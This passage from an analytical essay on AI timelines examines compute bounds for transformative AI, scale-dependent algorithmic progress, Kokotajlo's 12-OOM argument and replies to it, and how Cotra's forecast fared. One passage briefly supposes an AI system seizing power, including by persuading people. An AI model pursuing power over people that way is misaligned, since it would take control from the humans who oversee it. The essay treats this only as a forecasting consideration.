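The extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, so a small error in the measured trends could change the totals a lot. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer trends by 25%, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. Researchers have put far less work into scaling LSTMs than into scaling transformers, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The study stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

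Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found larger gains at small scale. They combined the publicly known training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models a 3.7-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues had put the gain from data at no more than threefold and called that estimate highly uncertain. Some of the ideas that help small runs may therefore concern training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not vary in their experiments.

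Gundlach and colleagues also show how growth in compute can look like a stream of new ideas. They consider a series of transformers of the same design, trained with more compute each year. Compared with an LSTM, the series appears to become 63% more efficient every year. Compared with a slightly simpler transformer, it is always twice as efficient, so it shows no improvement. Someone who expects a shortcut soon because algorithms have improved steadily may partly be counting one idea, the 2017 transformer, repeatedly. If she also expects compute to stop growing, she should expect less from new ideas.

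New ideas may also depend on compute because scale affects whether researchers notice them. If an idea's advantage is small in small runs, researchers may drop it before anyone pays for a large one. Gundlach and colleagues even raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale.

### What scale-dependent ideas mean for a bound

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows 63% a year while compute budgets grow about fourfold a year, so each tenfold increase in compute slightly more than doubles the advantage. Suppose a future idea's advantage over present methods doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. If present methods need 10³⁵ FLOP for transformative AI rather than 10⁴¹, the idea reduces the requirement by a factor 64 times smaller, but the compute still needed is about four orders of magnitude lower. A bound that rules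 out 10⁴¹ FLOP therefore makes the expected saving smaller but makes the idea more likely to bring transformative AI within reach.

The second effect doesn't require the saving to depend on scale. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that an idea will arrive that cuts the compute present methods need by a factor of a thousand, and expects the largest affordable run to be 10³⁰ FLOP. The idea is then enough only if present methods need 10³³ FLOP or less. She gives that a 40% chance, and puts another 40% on requirements between 10³³ and 10³⁵ FLOP and 20% on higher ones. If the idea's arrival is independent of the requirement, the chance that it arrives and is enough is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. When she learns that the requirement is at most 10³⁵ FLOP, her probability that the idea would be enough rises from 40% to 50%, and the chance that it arrives and is enough rises from 12% to 15%, while her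 credence that it will arrive stays at 30%.

The same bound can therefore have different implications for whether a shortcut is coming and whether a shortcut will make transformative AI affordable. The difference matters for ideas that improve present methods, because the compute still needed after an improvement depends on how much those methods needed before it. It matters much less for something like Byrnes's brain-like algorithm, whose compute needs would depend on how the brain learns.

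Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme model of scale-dependence, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, after which capability stays at T² unless compute increases. As an invented example, suppose the algorithms of 2020 could make full use of 10²³ FLOP and would have produced transformative AI with 10³⁵ FLOP. Transformative AI then requires a capability of 10²³ × 10³⁵ = 10⁵⁸, so even perfect algorithms would need 10²⁹ FLOP. If the algorithms of 2020 had needed 10⁴¹ FLOP, the minimum would be 10³². In this model, lowering the upper bound on the compute old methods needed also lowers the upper bound on the minimum for any new idea. The model still rules out training transformative AI on one graphics card, whatever anyone discovers.

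### Did researchers find what they were looking for?

Cunningham and colleagues think Gundlach's results show conclusively that it is wrong to treat algorithms and compute as separate factors that multiply. But they offer another explanation for the pattern, which is that researchers may have developed algorithms that favour large scale because they were scaling up. A lab that expects ten times more compute next year has little reason to look for a method that works best with this year's compute. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors work on whatever prices and resources make worthwhile. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to ideas that get more out of small training runs, as some academic labs already do.

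If this is right, the past dependence on scale reflects the compute that researchers had and expected to have, and there may be no lower limit like the one in the extreme model. There could be shortcuts that need little compute and that nobody has had much reason to look for. A forecaster could then treat these shortcuts as independent of how much compute present methods need.

The NanoGPT speedrun gives this reply some support. Its contributors have to work at small scale, and since May 2024 they have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two, through 82 recorded improvements. However, the contest measures time, so some of the gain may come from using the hardware better rather than from reducing the number of operations. A 33-fold speedup of one small model is also far smaller than the savings that a low-compute route to transformative AI would need. Still, the speedrun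 shows that people can find substantial improvements at small scale when they try, which makes the extreme model doubtful as a general law.

### Money and people

The success of scaling could also make new ideas less likely by drawing money and researchers away from other approaches. Sutskever told Patel that scaling had led everyone to do the same thing. If he is right, few people may look for alternatives while current methods keep improving, as in the third row of the first table.

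But success also funds more research. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading labs have grown two- to threefold a year. The number of researchers working on unusual ideas may rise even if their share of the field falls. If the share falls from 20% to 10% while the field grows fourfold, the number doubles. There is little evidence about which effect is larger, so this link alone is a weak reason to raise or lower a credence.

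The link also depends on investors and researchers, who respond to results from models already trained at scales that companies can afford. An argument that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough doesn't change those results, so it should affect a forecaster's view of what people will work on only if it changes what she expects from the next few generations of models.

### The 2026 pretraining record

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, shows how fast the company's base models have improved. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet had reasoning training. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and the newest models are below 0.8.

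In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss figures. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Under an ordinary scaling law, each further increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before. Steady growth in compute would therefore have produced a slowdown, so compute jumped, the methods improved, or both.

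OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. A commenter in gw's Shortform (2026) gives a more detailed account, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept improving their methods. In early 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of improvements at once, and began using compute it already had. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi mentions Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, but doubts it.

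If gw is right, researchers kept finding new ideas while OpenAI's pretraining runs were not growing, which suggests that they don't need ever larger final runs to find them. But the ideas reduced the loss only when they were used in a new large run. The curve combines the contributions of ideas and compute, so a forecaster can't use it to estimate how many of those improvements would have appeared with less compute. It gives her no good reason to assume that new ideas are independent of compute, or to reject that assumption.

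Pretraining loss also leaves out much of the progress. Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), pointed out that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his post, gives some of his figures. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

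According to the same report, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and many used far less. Even 10²⁶ FLOP is under five times the estimate for GPT-4, which is much less capable, so better methods and data must account for a large part of the improvement. This is good evidence that ideas can improve models a lot without much larger training runs, but not that researchers would have found those ideas without large amounts of compute for experiments.

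### When present methods find the ideas

Pachocki's post also suggests a more direct reason that new ideas depend on compute. When OpenAI began using a model with a loss of about 0.76, it started to solve open problems in mathematics one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research, where people have often missed simple insights for years. He considers an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027, and says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models.

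If present methods can produce good AI researchers, new ideas are likely to come sooner the better those methods scale, which matches the second row of the first table. New ideas would then depend partly on the compute required, because a lower requirement makes it more likely that developers can afford such researchers.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In METR's mid-2026 test on the NanoGPT speedrun, the two best AI agents improved an already highly optimised version by about 1% and 1.5%, with up to $10,000 to spend on each attempt. Each 1% improvement by people had cost roughly $2,500, though METR considers that figure very uncertain. Newer models may do much better. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that for AI's contribution to research to keep progress accelerating without more people or compute, each additional point on a capability index would have to raise research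 productivity by 15%. They estimated that the recent figure was at most about 9%, though rising. AI researchers also need compute for their experiments, so if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, a compute shortage would limit them too.

A bound of 10³⁵ FLOP is weak evidence about this effect, because present methods could meet that bound and still need far more compute than any developer can afford. The models of 2026 are much stronger evidence. Someone who has seen them prove theorems and help to design their successors should already be more confident that new ideas will come soon. If she also accepts that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough, she has little reason to become more confident still.

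## How much probability the bound moves to low compute levels

Kokotajlo had another argument for taking low compute requirements seriously, which doesn't depend on renormalising. He thought nobody knew enough about AI to be confident that 12 more OOMs would be enough and also confident that 6 would not. In the comments under *Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute*, he applied this to a reader who gives 80% to the first claim but has only 20% credence in 6 OOMs or fewer. The argument has five steps:

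1. The reader is 80% confident that 12 OOMs would be enough with the ideas of 2020.
2. If she gives only 20% to the first six OOMs, she must put 60% on the next six.
3. She then has only 20% for all higher requirements, so her distribution must fall steeply around 12 OOMs, which makes 11 far more likely than 13.
4. Nobody knows enough about AI to justify such a steep fall.
5. She should therefore put more than 20% on the first six OOMs.

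Kokotajlo drew the distribution as a grid of squares, each representing 1% of credence. He tried to be as charitable as he could to someone who doesn't want to believe that transformative AI is near. He put 1% on a requirement of 1 OOM, 2% on 2 OOMs and 3% on 3 OOMs, and only 2% on the possibility that even repeating natural selection would fail. The result still looked silly to him because it made 11 OOMs so much more likely than 13.

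The second step is arithmetic, but the third depends on where the reader puts her last 20%. Here are two ways to do it:

| Compute needed | Reader who keeps 10% for requirements above every anchor | Reader who uses a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 OOMs | 20% | 20% |
| 7 to 12 OOMs | 60% | 60% |
| 13 to 18 OOMs | 10% | 19% |
| Over 18 OOMs | 10% | 1% |

Like Cotra, the first reader reserves 10% for requirements above the evolution anchor, which is 18 OOMs above GPT-3. She gives an average of 10 percentage points to each OOM from 7 to 12 and less than 2 to each from 13 to 18. This is the steep fall that Kokotajlo objected to. The second reader's curve is centred on 9 OOMs with a standard deviation of about 3.6. She doesn't claim to know the requirement precisely, since she gives 10% to 11 OOMs and 7% to 13, but she has almost ruled out the possibility that present methods would fail at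 any scale.

So the argument causes the most trouble for people who think present methods will probably work but still take seriously the hypothesis that new ideas are needed. Shimi's reply could help them. He reasoned that if 12 OOMs were not enough, the problem must be fundamentally difficult in some way, and a thirteenth would be unlikely to help. He said this reasoning felt weird to him and might be completely wrong, but it makes sense if the difficulty is a need for new ideas. Someone who gives 15% to the hypothesis that present methods fail at any scale has no reason to put any of that 15% on 13 OOMs just to make her distribution smoother.

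She still has to explain the rest of her distribution. With 15% on failure at any scale and 80% on 12 OOMs or fewer, she has 5% left for the possibility that present methods work but need more than 12 OOMs. If present methods work, she is 94% confident that 12 OOMs are enough, but only 24% confident that 6 are. That is a lot of confidence about a quantity nobody has measured, so a weaker form of Kokotajlo's objection still applies.

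He also stated it as a limit, that anyone who puts 60% or more on the range from 7 to 12 OOMs is overconfident. Subtracting 60 points from a reader's credence in 12 OOMs or fewer gives the least she can put on the first six:

| Credence that 12 OOMs are enough | Least credence that 6 are enough |
|---|---|
| 90% | 30% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 65% | 5% |
| 55% | No minimum |

In practice he argued for more probability at low compute levels than this, saying that someone with 80% at 12 OOMs should have at least 50% by 9 and perhaps 25% by 6. The bell curve in the first table has 50% by 9 and 20% by 6, so a reader with that distribution would nearly agree with him on these figures.

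### Why 11 or 10 might also be enough

Kokotajlo's other reason was that nothing special happens at 12 OOMs. He thought the arguments in his post were almost as strong for 11 OOMs as for 12, and almost as strong for 10 as for 11. His estimates partly support this, since he put OmegaStar and the training of Amp(GPT-7) at about 11 OOMs above GPT-3.

If a reader agrees, the post should also lower her credence in requirements near the top of the 7 to 12 OOM range. The lowest levels then gain more than they would from renormalising alone. With the earlier starting credences of 30%, 35% and 35% for the three ranges, renormalising alone raised the first six OOMs from 30% to 46%. If she also concludes from the post that 9 OOMs would be enough, and half of her middle 35% was on levels above 9, her credence in the first six OOMs rises to 63%.

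Collman entirely agreed with this point. He had assumed that readers would not use a similar argument to conclude that 9 OOMs were almost certainly enough. But he still expected that some readers who did conclude this would raise their credence in 5 to 8 OOMs proportionately more than their credence in 1 to 4.

Another commenter thought Kokotajlo's estimates were too low, at least for a system capable of seizing power. A StarCraft game takes thousands of actions, while winning a war might take billions, and the real world is much more complicated to perceive. The commenter thought that correcting OmegaStar's requirements for both differences would bring them closer to Cotra's. Kokotajlo expected practice on many shorter games to carry over to longer plans. He also thought that a system could gain power by persuading people, without controlling robots. If the commenter is right, there is less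 reason to think that 10 or 11 OOMs would be enough. But the commenter was considering a takeover, and still thought the post made a strong case that something crazy would happen by 2030 unless scaling laws broke down.

### What a plan for 12 OOMs shows about 6

Shimi at first misread the post as putting most of the probability at 10³⁵ FLOP, rather than at or below that amount. After he noticed the mistake, he still saw no argument in the post for any amount of compute much below 12 OOMs, and he then made his objection about the trillion dollars and the million. He later conceded that Kokotajlo was right about how a single distribution should change.

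A trillion dollars and a million dollars are also six OOMs apart, so the steepness argument applies to his example. How steep the buyer's distribution can reasonably be depends on what the buyer knows. A buyer who has priced similar projects may have good reason to think that a trillion dollars is plenty and a million is far too little, but a buyer who has no idea what the product is made of does not. Kokotajlo thought AI researchers in 2021 were more like the second buyer.

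Kokotajlo's choice of 12 OOMs has a good explanation, so it is weak evidence that he couldn't make the case for 6. He took the number from Cotra's report, where it marks the median, so asking about it was a simple way to find out who disagreed with her. He had spent a few months thinking about the report and trying different settings in its spreadsheet, and he found that the largest source of disagreement between his dates and hers was how they distributed probability over training compute. Shimi wanted the post itself to include these reasons, to answer readers who suspected that Kokotajlo couldn't argue for less.

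Kokotajlo had separate reasons for taking low requirements seriously. Larger language models had gained new abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples, and he expected more to appear with scale. He also noted that AI models were approaching the size of the human brain, which he put at roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ artificial synapses. Because these reasons concern low compute levels directly, a reader who finds them convincing can raise her credence in 6 OOMs without relying on any upper bound.

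### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed the argument with Kokotajlo, who had reviewed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Carlsmith was forecasting highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its strategic situation, which may arrive earlier or later than transformative AI.

Carlsmith first understood Kokotajlo to mean that anyone with 80% by 12 OOMs must have at least 40% by 6. He objected that this seemed to require an even spread over all 12 levels, a much stronger requirement than avoiding a spike near the top. Kokotajlo answered by drawing the least spiky distribution he could with 80% by 12 OOMs. He asked Carlsmith to consider how confidently someone with that distribution would be distinguishing between two similar and equally outlandish scenarios.

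Carlsmith then accepted something close to the argument for a person with 80% credence that 12 OOMs would be enough. His own credence was lower, so he could put more than half of it above 6 OOMs without a steep fall in probability. Kokotajlo agreed that a person with, for example, 55% credence in 12 OOMs could reasonably have little credence in 6 OOMs.

By then Carlsmith's credence that 12 OOMs would be enough was 65%, and he gave 35% to the narrower claim that they would be enough for models trained with quick feedback. His credence in 10²⁹ FLOP or less, which is 6 OOMs above GPT-3, was 25%. Kokotajlo adjusted Cotra's distribution to match these figures:

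| Compute needed with the ideas of 2020 | Credence | Average per OOM |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 OOMs | 25% | 4.2 points |
| 7 to 12 OOMs | 40% | 6.7 points |
| 13 to 50 OOMs | 25% | 0.7 points |
| More than 50 OOMs | 10% | – |

The average for 13 to 50 OOMs is low only because the range is so long. Most of that 25% can lie just above 12 OOMs, so the distribution doesn't need a sudden drop. Kokotajlo said he had made the distribution as smooth and reasonable as he could. He and Carlsmith therefore agreed about what shapes are believable but disagreed about how likely 12 OOMs were to be enough. A weaker bound leaves a person much freer to think low requirements are unlikely.

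They also disagreed about what scaling would achieve. Carlsmith cited results from Gopher, a DeepMind language model, which suggested that extra scale helped less with mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense. Language models have since become very good at mathematics, but only after developers also changed their training methods, so this is weak evidence that scale alone would have been enough.

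Developers may now have covered roughly the first six OOMs. If training runs kept growing fourfold a year after GPT-4, the largest passed 10²⁶ FLOP within two years, 3 OOMs above GPT-3. If better methods have also tripled the value of each operation every year since 2020, they have added nearly 3 more. Today's models do work that would take skilled people a day or more, but they have not made the economy grow ten times faster. If a reader with Carlsmith's figures concluded that the first six OOMs were not enough, she would renormalise and assign 53% to the next six. That may be too low, because the abilities of today's models make it more likely that a little more compute will be enough. It is also too early to be sure that the first six were not enough, since companies need time to put new models to use.

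### Two claims about who gains most

Collman and Kokotajlo disagreed about how the post should change the probability of each compute level. Collman expected a small increase at the lowest levels, a larger one in the middle and a fall at the top. He was unsure where each change would begin, but he put the first somewhere below 6 OOMs and the second between 4 and 13. Kokotajlo expected the largest increase at the lowest levels.

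By Bayes' theorem, how much probability moves to low compute levels depends on how likely a convincing argument for 12 OOMs would be at each possible true level. Kokotajlo thought that if the true level were above 12, a convincing argument would be about a tenth as likely as an unconvincing one, which gives a convincing argument a probability of 9%. The other probabilities below are invented to illustrate the two views.

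| Compute needed | Credence before | Chance of a convincing argument, Collman's view | Credence after | Chance of a convincing argument, Kokotajlo's view | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 OOMs | 30% | 45% | 30% | 80% | 54% |
| 7 to 12 OOMs | 35% | 80% | 63% | 50% | 39% |
| Over 12 OOMs | 35% | 9% | 7% | 9% | 7% |

Both readers end up 93% confident that 12 OOMs are enough, but one has 30% on the first six and the other has 54%.

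To choose between them, we can ask what researchers would have seen in 2021 if the true requirement were low. If present methods needed only 3 more OOMs and improved steadily all the way, the models of 2020 would already have been most of the way to transformative AI. Their results would probably have looked promising, and it would have been easy to argue that 12 OOMs were enough, so this case supports Kokotajlo's view.

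But if the requirement were low only because of a sudden, unforeseen effect at slightly more compute, the models of 2020 would have looked the same as if it were high, and the argument would have been no easier to make. Collman had this case in mind. He thought something radically unexpected would have to happen for 1 OOM to be enough, and that the post had no bearing on whether it would. His conclusion follows, since he based most of his credence in low levels on such unexpected payoffs. A reader who expects steady improvement should update in a way closer to what Kokotajlo described.

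Collman and Kokotajlo may also have been measuring different things. Collman labelled each level by the compute at which transformative AI first arrives, which a new idea could reduce. Kokotajlo's post was about how much compute transformative AI would need using the ideas of 2020. A low requirement with those ideas makes it much more likely that someone could argue convincingly for 12 OOMs, but a low requirement for the first system may not, because it might depend on an idea that nobody had in 2021.

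### Spreading credence evenly

In the comments under Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky, a critic asked what would change if repeating evolution took 10⁶⁰ operations instead of the 10⁴³ that Yudkowsky quoted. Paul Christiano answered that if the upper limit is 20 orders of magnitude (OOMs) above present compute, a typical OOM gets about 5% of the probability, and if it is 40 OOMs above, a typical OOM gets about 2.5%. At those rates, lowering the upper limit from 40 OOMs above present compute to 20 doubles the probability that the next six OOMs will be enough, from 15% to 30%.

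The critic asked whether Christiano would say the same about any algorithm, and Christiano said he broadly would. If 10⁴³ FLOP is enough for some task and 10²³ is not, he would start by giving 10³³ a 50% chance of being enough. He described this as a guess for someone who knows nothing else. The critic thought this was wild, and said there were trivial cases in which we know both how much compute a simple method uses and how little the task requires.

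Two standard problems in computer science show when the rule works: sorting a list and finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The slow method for each is to try every possibility. The faster method for sorting is merge sort, which repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones. The faster method for the round trip is the Held–Karp algorithm, which finds the best route through each group of cities and reuses the results.

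| Problem | Possibilities the slow method tries | Approximate steps in the faster method | Halfway point on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 20 items | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 70 | 10⁹ |
| Sort 40 items | 8 × 10⁴⁷ | 180 | 10²⁴ |
| Visit 25 cities | 3 × 10²³ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10¹¹ |
| Visit 40 cities | 10⁴⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 10²³ |

The last column shows the estimate someone would get from Christiano's rule if they knew only the slow method and that the task takes at least one step. The estimate is fairly close for 25 cities but far too high for sorting, and it gets worse as the list grows. Going from 20 items to 40 adds more than 29 OOMs to the number of steps the slow method needs, but less than triples the number merge sort needs. So knowing how many steps it takes to try every order is almost no help in estimating how many merge sort takes. The rule's estimate can also be too low. To be certain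 that a name is missing from an unsorted list of a trillion names, a computer has to check all trillion, but the rule would give an estimate of a million.

These examples support the critic's point that a very large saving often comes from a different kind of algorithm, whose compute needs have little to do with the old one's. The critic thought savings of a factor of ten were common, because programs often contain that much waste, but called it practically miraculous to save a factor of 10¹⁰ without changing the kind of algorithm. Christiano thought reductions from, say, 10⁴⁰ to 10³⁰ were routine in traditional algorithms, and that the faster algorithm was often very similar to the slow one. The round-trip example gives him some support, since both methods search through routes and both need much more compute as cities are added. A few textbook problems can't show which pattern is more common,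 but they show that the even spread is a rough starting guess that a little knowledge of the problem should often override.

Christiano himself did not always spread his credence evenly over OOMs. If the limits were 2^(2^10) and 2^(2^100), that rule would give a guess of about 2^(2^99), but he would guess about 2^(2^50). For such enormous numbers, he preferred to spread his credence over a different scale. The rule therefore depends on the choice of scale, which the bound does not determine.

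The size of the shift also depends on the lowest compute requirement considered possible. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses Cotra's work to set a central training requirement of 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, with a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. If someone treated this as the full range of possibilities, an upper bound of 10³⁵ FLOP would narrow it to 10³³ to 10³⁵, and she would still have no credence in 10²⁹ FLOP being enough. If her range started at 10²³ instead, with her credence spread evenly across orders of magnitude, the same bound would give her 50% credence that 10²⁹ FLOP is enough.

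The critic's other objection was that a limit derived from evolution might not apply to neural networks. They might stop improving at some size and never reach human ability, even if an evolutionary search would eventually get there. The critic also thought that, if the smaller model had failed, going from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁶ parameters was much more likely to succeed than going from 10²⁶ to 10³¹. Christiano replied that an unknown number is generally more likely to fall in the lower range anyway. That reply fits poorly with an even spread, which makes the two ranges equally likely before anyone has tried either.

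The critic is right about neural networks of a fixed design. A limit on evolutionary search doesn't apply to them unless they can do whatever the search does. But Christiano's rule also covers the best result that any method could achieve. If evolution is one of the available methods, the method that needs the least compute can't need more than evolution does.

### Low requirements with and without new ideas

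The steepness argument and Carlsmith's figures are about how much compute transformative AI would need with the ideas of 2020. Any probability they add to 6 OOMs therefore goes to the hypothesis that present methods are enough at that level, through either steady improvement or an unexpected payoff, and none goes to hypotheses that new ideas are needed.

The argument also can't be extended to new ideas by applying it to first-system compute, because that distribution could reasonably have two peaks. Someone might expect either a brain-like algorithm that runs on a graphics card or an enormous version of present methods, with little chance of anything in between. Their distribution would be steep because the two routes need very different amounts of compute, not because of overconfidence about either. Shimi likewise came to picture a separate distribution for each route to transformative AI,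 and thought the post should change only the one for present methods.

Christiano's rule can cover new ideas, because he would apply it to "any method we can discover in 100 years". Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that present methods need 10²⁹ FLOP or less. For the discoverable method that needs the least compute, she spreads her credence evenly over the orders of magnitude from 10²³ to 10⁴³ FLOP, which gives a 30% chance that it needs 10²⁹ or less. The extra 5 percentage points are her credence that present methods need more than 10²⁹ FLOP but a method based on a new idea would not. If she lowers the upper limit to 10³⁵, the 30% becomes 50%. If her 25% for present methods stays the same, her credence in such an idea rises from 5% to 25%.

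Most of that increase comes from the rule, which is meant for someone with no other information. A forecaster who already has reasons for her views about new ideas, such as how hard researchers look for ways to use less compute, should give the rule much less weight. The lower limit is also hard to justify, because Cotra's reason for starting near 10²³ FLOP doesn't apply to methods nobody has thought of. If the forecaster lowers the limit to 10¹⁷ FLOP and still spreads her probability evenly up to 10³⁵, her credence that 10²⁹ would be enough rises from 50% to 67%, although she has learned nothing new about AI.

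## What the bound implies about dates and about which route comes first

A forecaster who accepts a compute bound may remain just as confident that somebody will find a shortcut idea by 2045, but become less confident that the idea will produce the first transformative AI. The second claim depends both on when researchers have the idea and on whether scaled-up present methods produce transformative AI sooner.

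Suppose that each year until transformative AI arrives, there is a 2% chance that a new idea leads to it and a 1% chance that scaling does. Ideas then come first about two times in three. If a forecaster accepts an upper bound on the compute present methods need and raises the yearly chance for scaling to 3%, ideas come first about two times in five.

| Claim | Scaling at 1% a year | Scaling at 3% a year |
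|---|---|---|
| The idea would turn up within 20 years if scaling didn't get there first | 33% | 33% |
| The idea comes first, however long it takes | 67% | 40% |
| The idea comes first and does so within 20 years | 30% | 25% |
| Transformative AI arrives within 20 years by either route | 45% | 64% |

To find the chance that at least one route has worked by a given date, she multiplies the chances that each has failed and subtracts the result from 1. If she gives ideas a 30% chance of working by 2045 and scaling a 20% chance, the total is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. If the bound raises scaling's chance to 40%, the total is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58%. She now expects transformative AI sooner without any new reason to think the idea will arrive earlier.

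The multiplication assumes that the two routes are independent. The second total is 40% if ideas succeed only in circumstances where scaling also succeeds, and 70% if the two never succeed in the same circumstances.

### When the bound is far away

Turning a bound on the compute required into a date also takes a forecast of how much compute will be available. Kokotajlo's reviewers thought his argument relied on developers soon getting 12 more orders of magnitude of compute, which they doubted would happen. From a quick look at Cotra's report, they had the impression that almost all the hardware improvement it forecast would come from technologies that did not yet work or could not yet scale. If so, the route that was supposed to need no new ideas would need several new ideas in hardware. They added that bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between chips, grows far more slowly than compute.

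Kokotajlo replied in the comments under *Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute* that his argument didn't depend on such rapid growth in compute. Cotra gave 12 OOMs a 50% chance of being enough for transformative AI. A reader who raises that to 80% and otherwise keeps the shape of her distribution should expect transformative AI in the late 2030s. He accepted that someone could instead put all the extra probability between 9 and 12 OOMs. That would leave the probability of early dates unchanged, because he expected developers to cross only about 6 OOMs in the short term.

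Shimi considered separate routes to transformative AI, each with a chance of being first and a distribution over dates. He imagined a reader who thinks that scaling up present methods will probably not be the first route to succeed. Kokotajlo's post might change when she expects that route to succeed, but Shimi saw no reason for it to change which route she expects to come first. An argument about an amount of compute that developers could get soon would change both.

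Suppose a new idea has a 2% chance of arriving each year, and a reader thinks present methods might succeed in 20 years, in 50 years or never. She later accepts a bound that rules out "never".

| What she believes about present methods | 20 years | 50 years | Never | A new idea comes first | Transformative AI within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bound | 30% | 30% | 40% | 69% | 53% |
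| She shares out the 40% in proportion | 50% | 50% | 0% | 48% | 67% |
| She moves all of the 40% to 50 years | 30% | 70% | 0% | 54% | 53% |
| She decides that they will take 50 years | 0% | 100% | 0% | 64% | 33% |

The third row is the case Kokotajlo allowed for. The reader's forecast for the next 20 years stays the same, but the chance that a new idea comes first falls from 69% to 54%, because scaling can now come first if no new idea turns up for 50 years. Shimi's reader can keep that chance unchanged only if she is nearly certain that another route will succeed within those 50 years. If a new idea had a 10% chance of turning up each year, the chance that one comes first would be 96% both before and after the bound.

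The reviewers also worried that the post might have the opposite effect to the one Kokotajlo intended. If the most convincing scenarios for scaling need more compute than anyone will have for decades, some readers might conclude that transformative AI is further off, as in the last row of the table. They might even think it more likely that a new idea comes first. A reader who started with 50% on 20 years and 50% on 50 years would raise that probability from 48% to 64%.

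But an upper bound can't justify that change, because it gives her no reason to rule out present methods succeeding in 20 years. To rule that out, she would need separate evidence that smaller amounts of compute are not enough. If the timing of new ideas is independent of how much compute present methods need, learning only that they need less than some limit can't make new ideas more likely to come first.

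### Cheaper routes and the latest plausible date

Cotra argues that developers will take her scaling route once they can afford it, unless somebody finds a cheaper one first. Transformative AI arrives when the first route succeeds, so it can't arrive later than it would have by scaling alone. The probability that it arrives by some date is therefore at least the probability that scaling would succeed by then. According to the passages quoted in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, she applied this reasoning even to an AI paradigm that doesn't build on modern machine learning at all.

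However, her model only estimates when developers could afford the compute, and they might need other things as well. She thought it would overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the very short term, such as by 2025, because suitable datasets, robustness testing or regulatory compliance might take longer than raising the money. She therefore treated its output as a rough central estimate. Some of her technical advisers still considered it too low.

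Because of this argument, people who expect transformative AI to come from a new idea have good reason to take the bound seriously when they forecast dates. But the argument doesn't help them predict which route will come first, because the latest date is the same whether a route that needs less compute has a 10% or a 90% chance of coming first.

What the bound implies about dates also depends on compute continuing to grow. Astral Codex Ten recounts the blogger Nostalgebraist's objection that Cotra's model did little more than assume that Moore's Law, the long-running fall in the price of computation, would continue indefinitely. In that case developers would eventually be able to afford any finite amount, including enough to simulate 500 million years of evolution. Astral Codex Ten replies that the model is still useful for estimating when, and expects artificial general intelligence (AGI)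 to arrive before Moore's Law fails. The objection is stronger against bounds that would take longer to reach, so a bound that requires another 40 years of cheaper chips is a weak guide to dates.

### How Cotra's forecast fared

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model that added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions in Davidson's model with data from Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten uses Crox's figures to work out what went wrong with both forecasts.

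Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency grew 3.0-fold instead of the expected 1.3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, faster algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the error. Most of the rest comes from developers training models for longer, which neither forecast included.

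Effective compute takes nearly 22 years to grow by 12 OOMs at 3.6-fold a year, but less than 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch AI's rates into Davidson's model, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Kokotajlo's change to the distribution of requirements had moved Cotra's forecast by a similar amount, from the 2050s to the late 2030s. How soon effective compute reaches a bound of 12 OOMs therefore depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, the input Cotra said she had spent the least time on.

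Astral Codex Ten reports later research in which the apparent speed of progress varied about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already found most of the easy efficiency gains on AlexNet, the image classifier behind Cotra's rate, but the hardest tasks still had much room for improvement. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed correctly that progress would be faster. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for such rates instead of distributions. The model had assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

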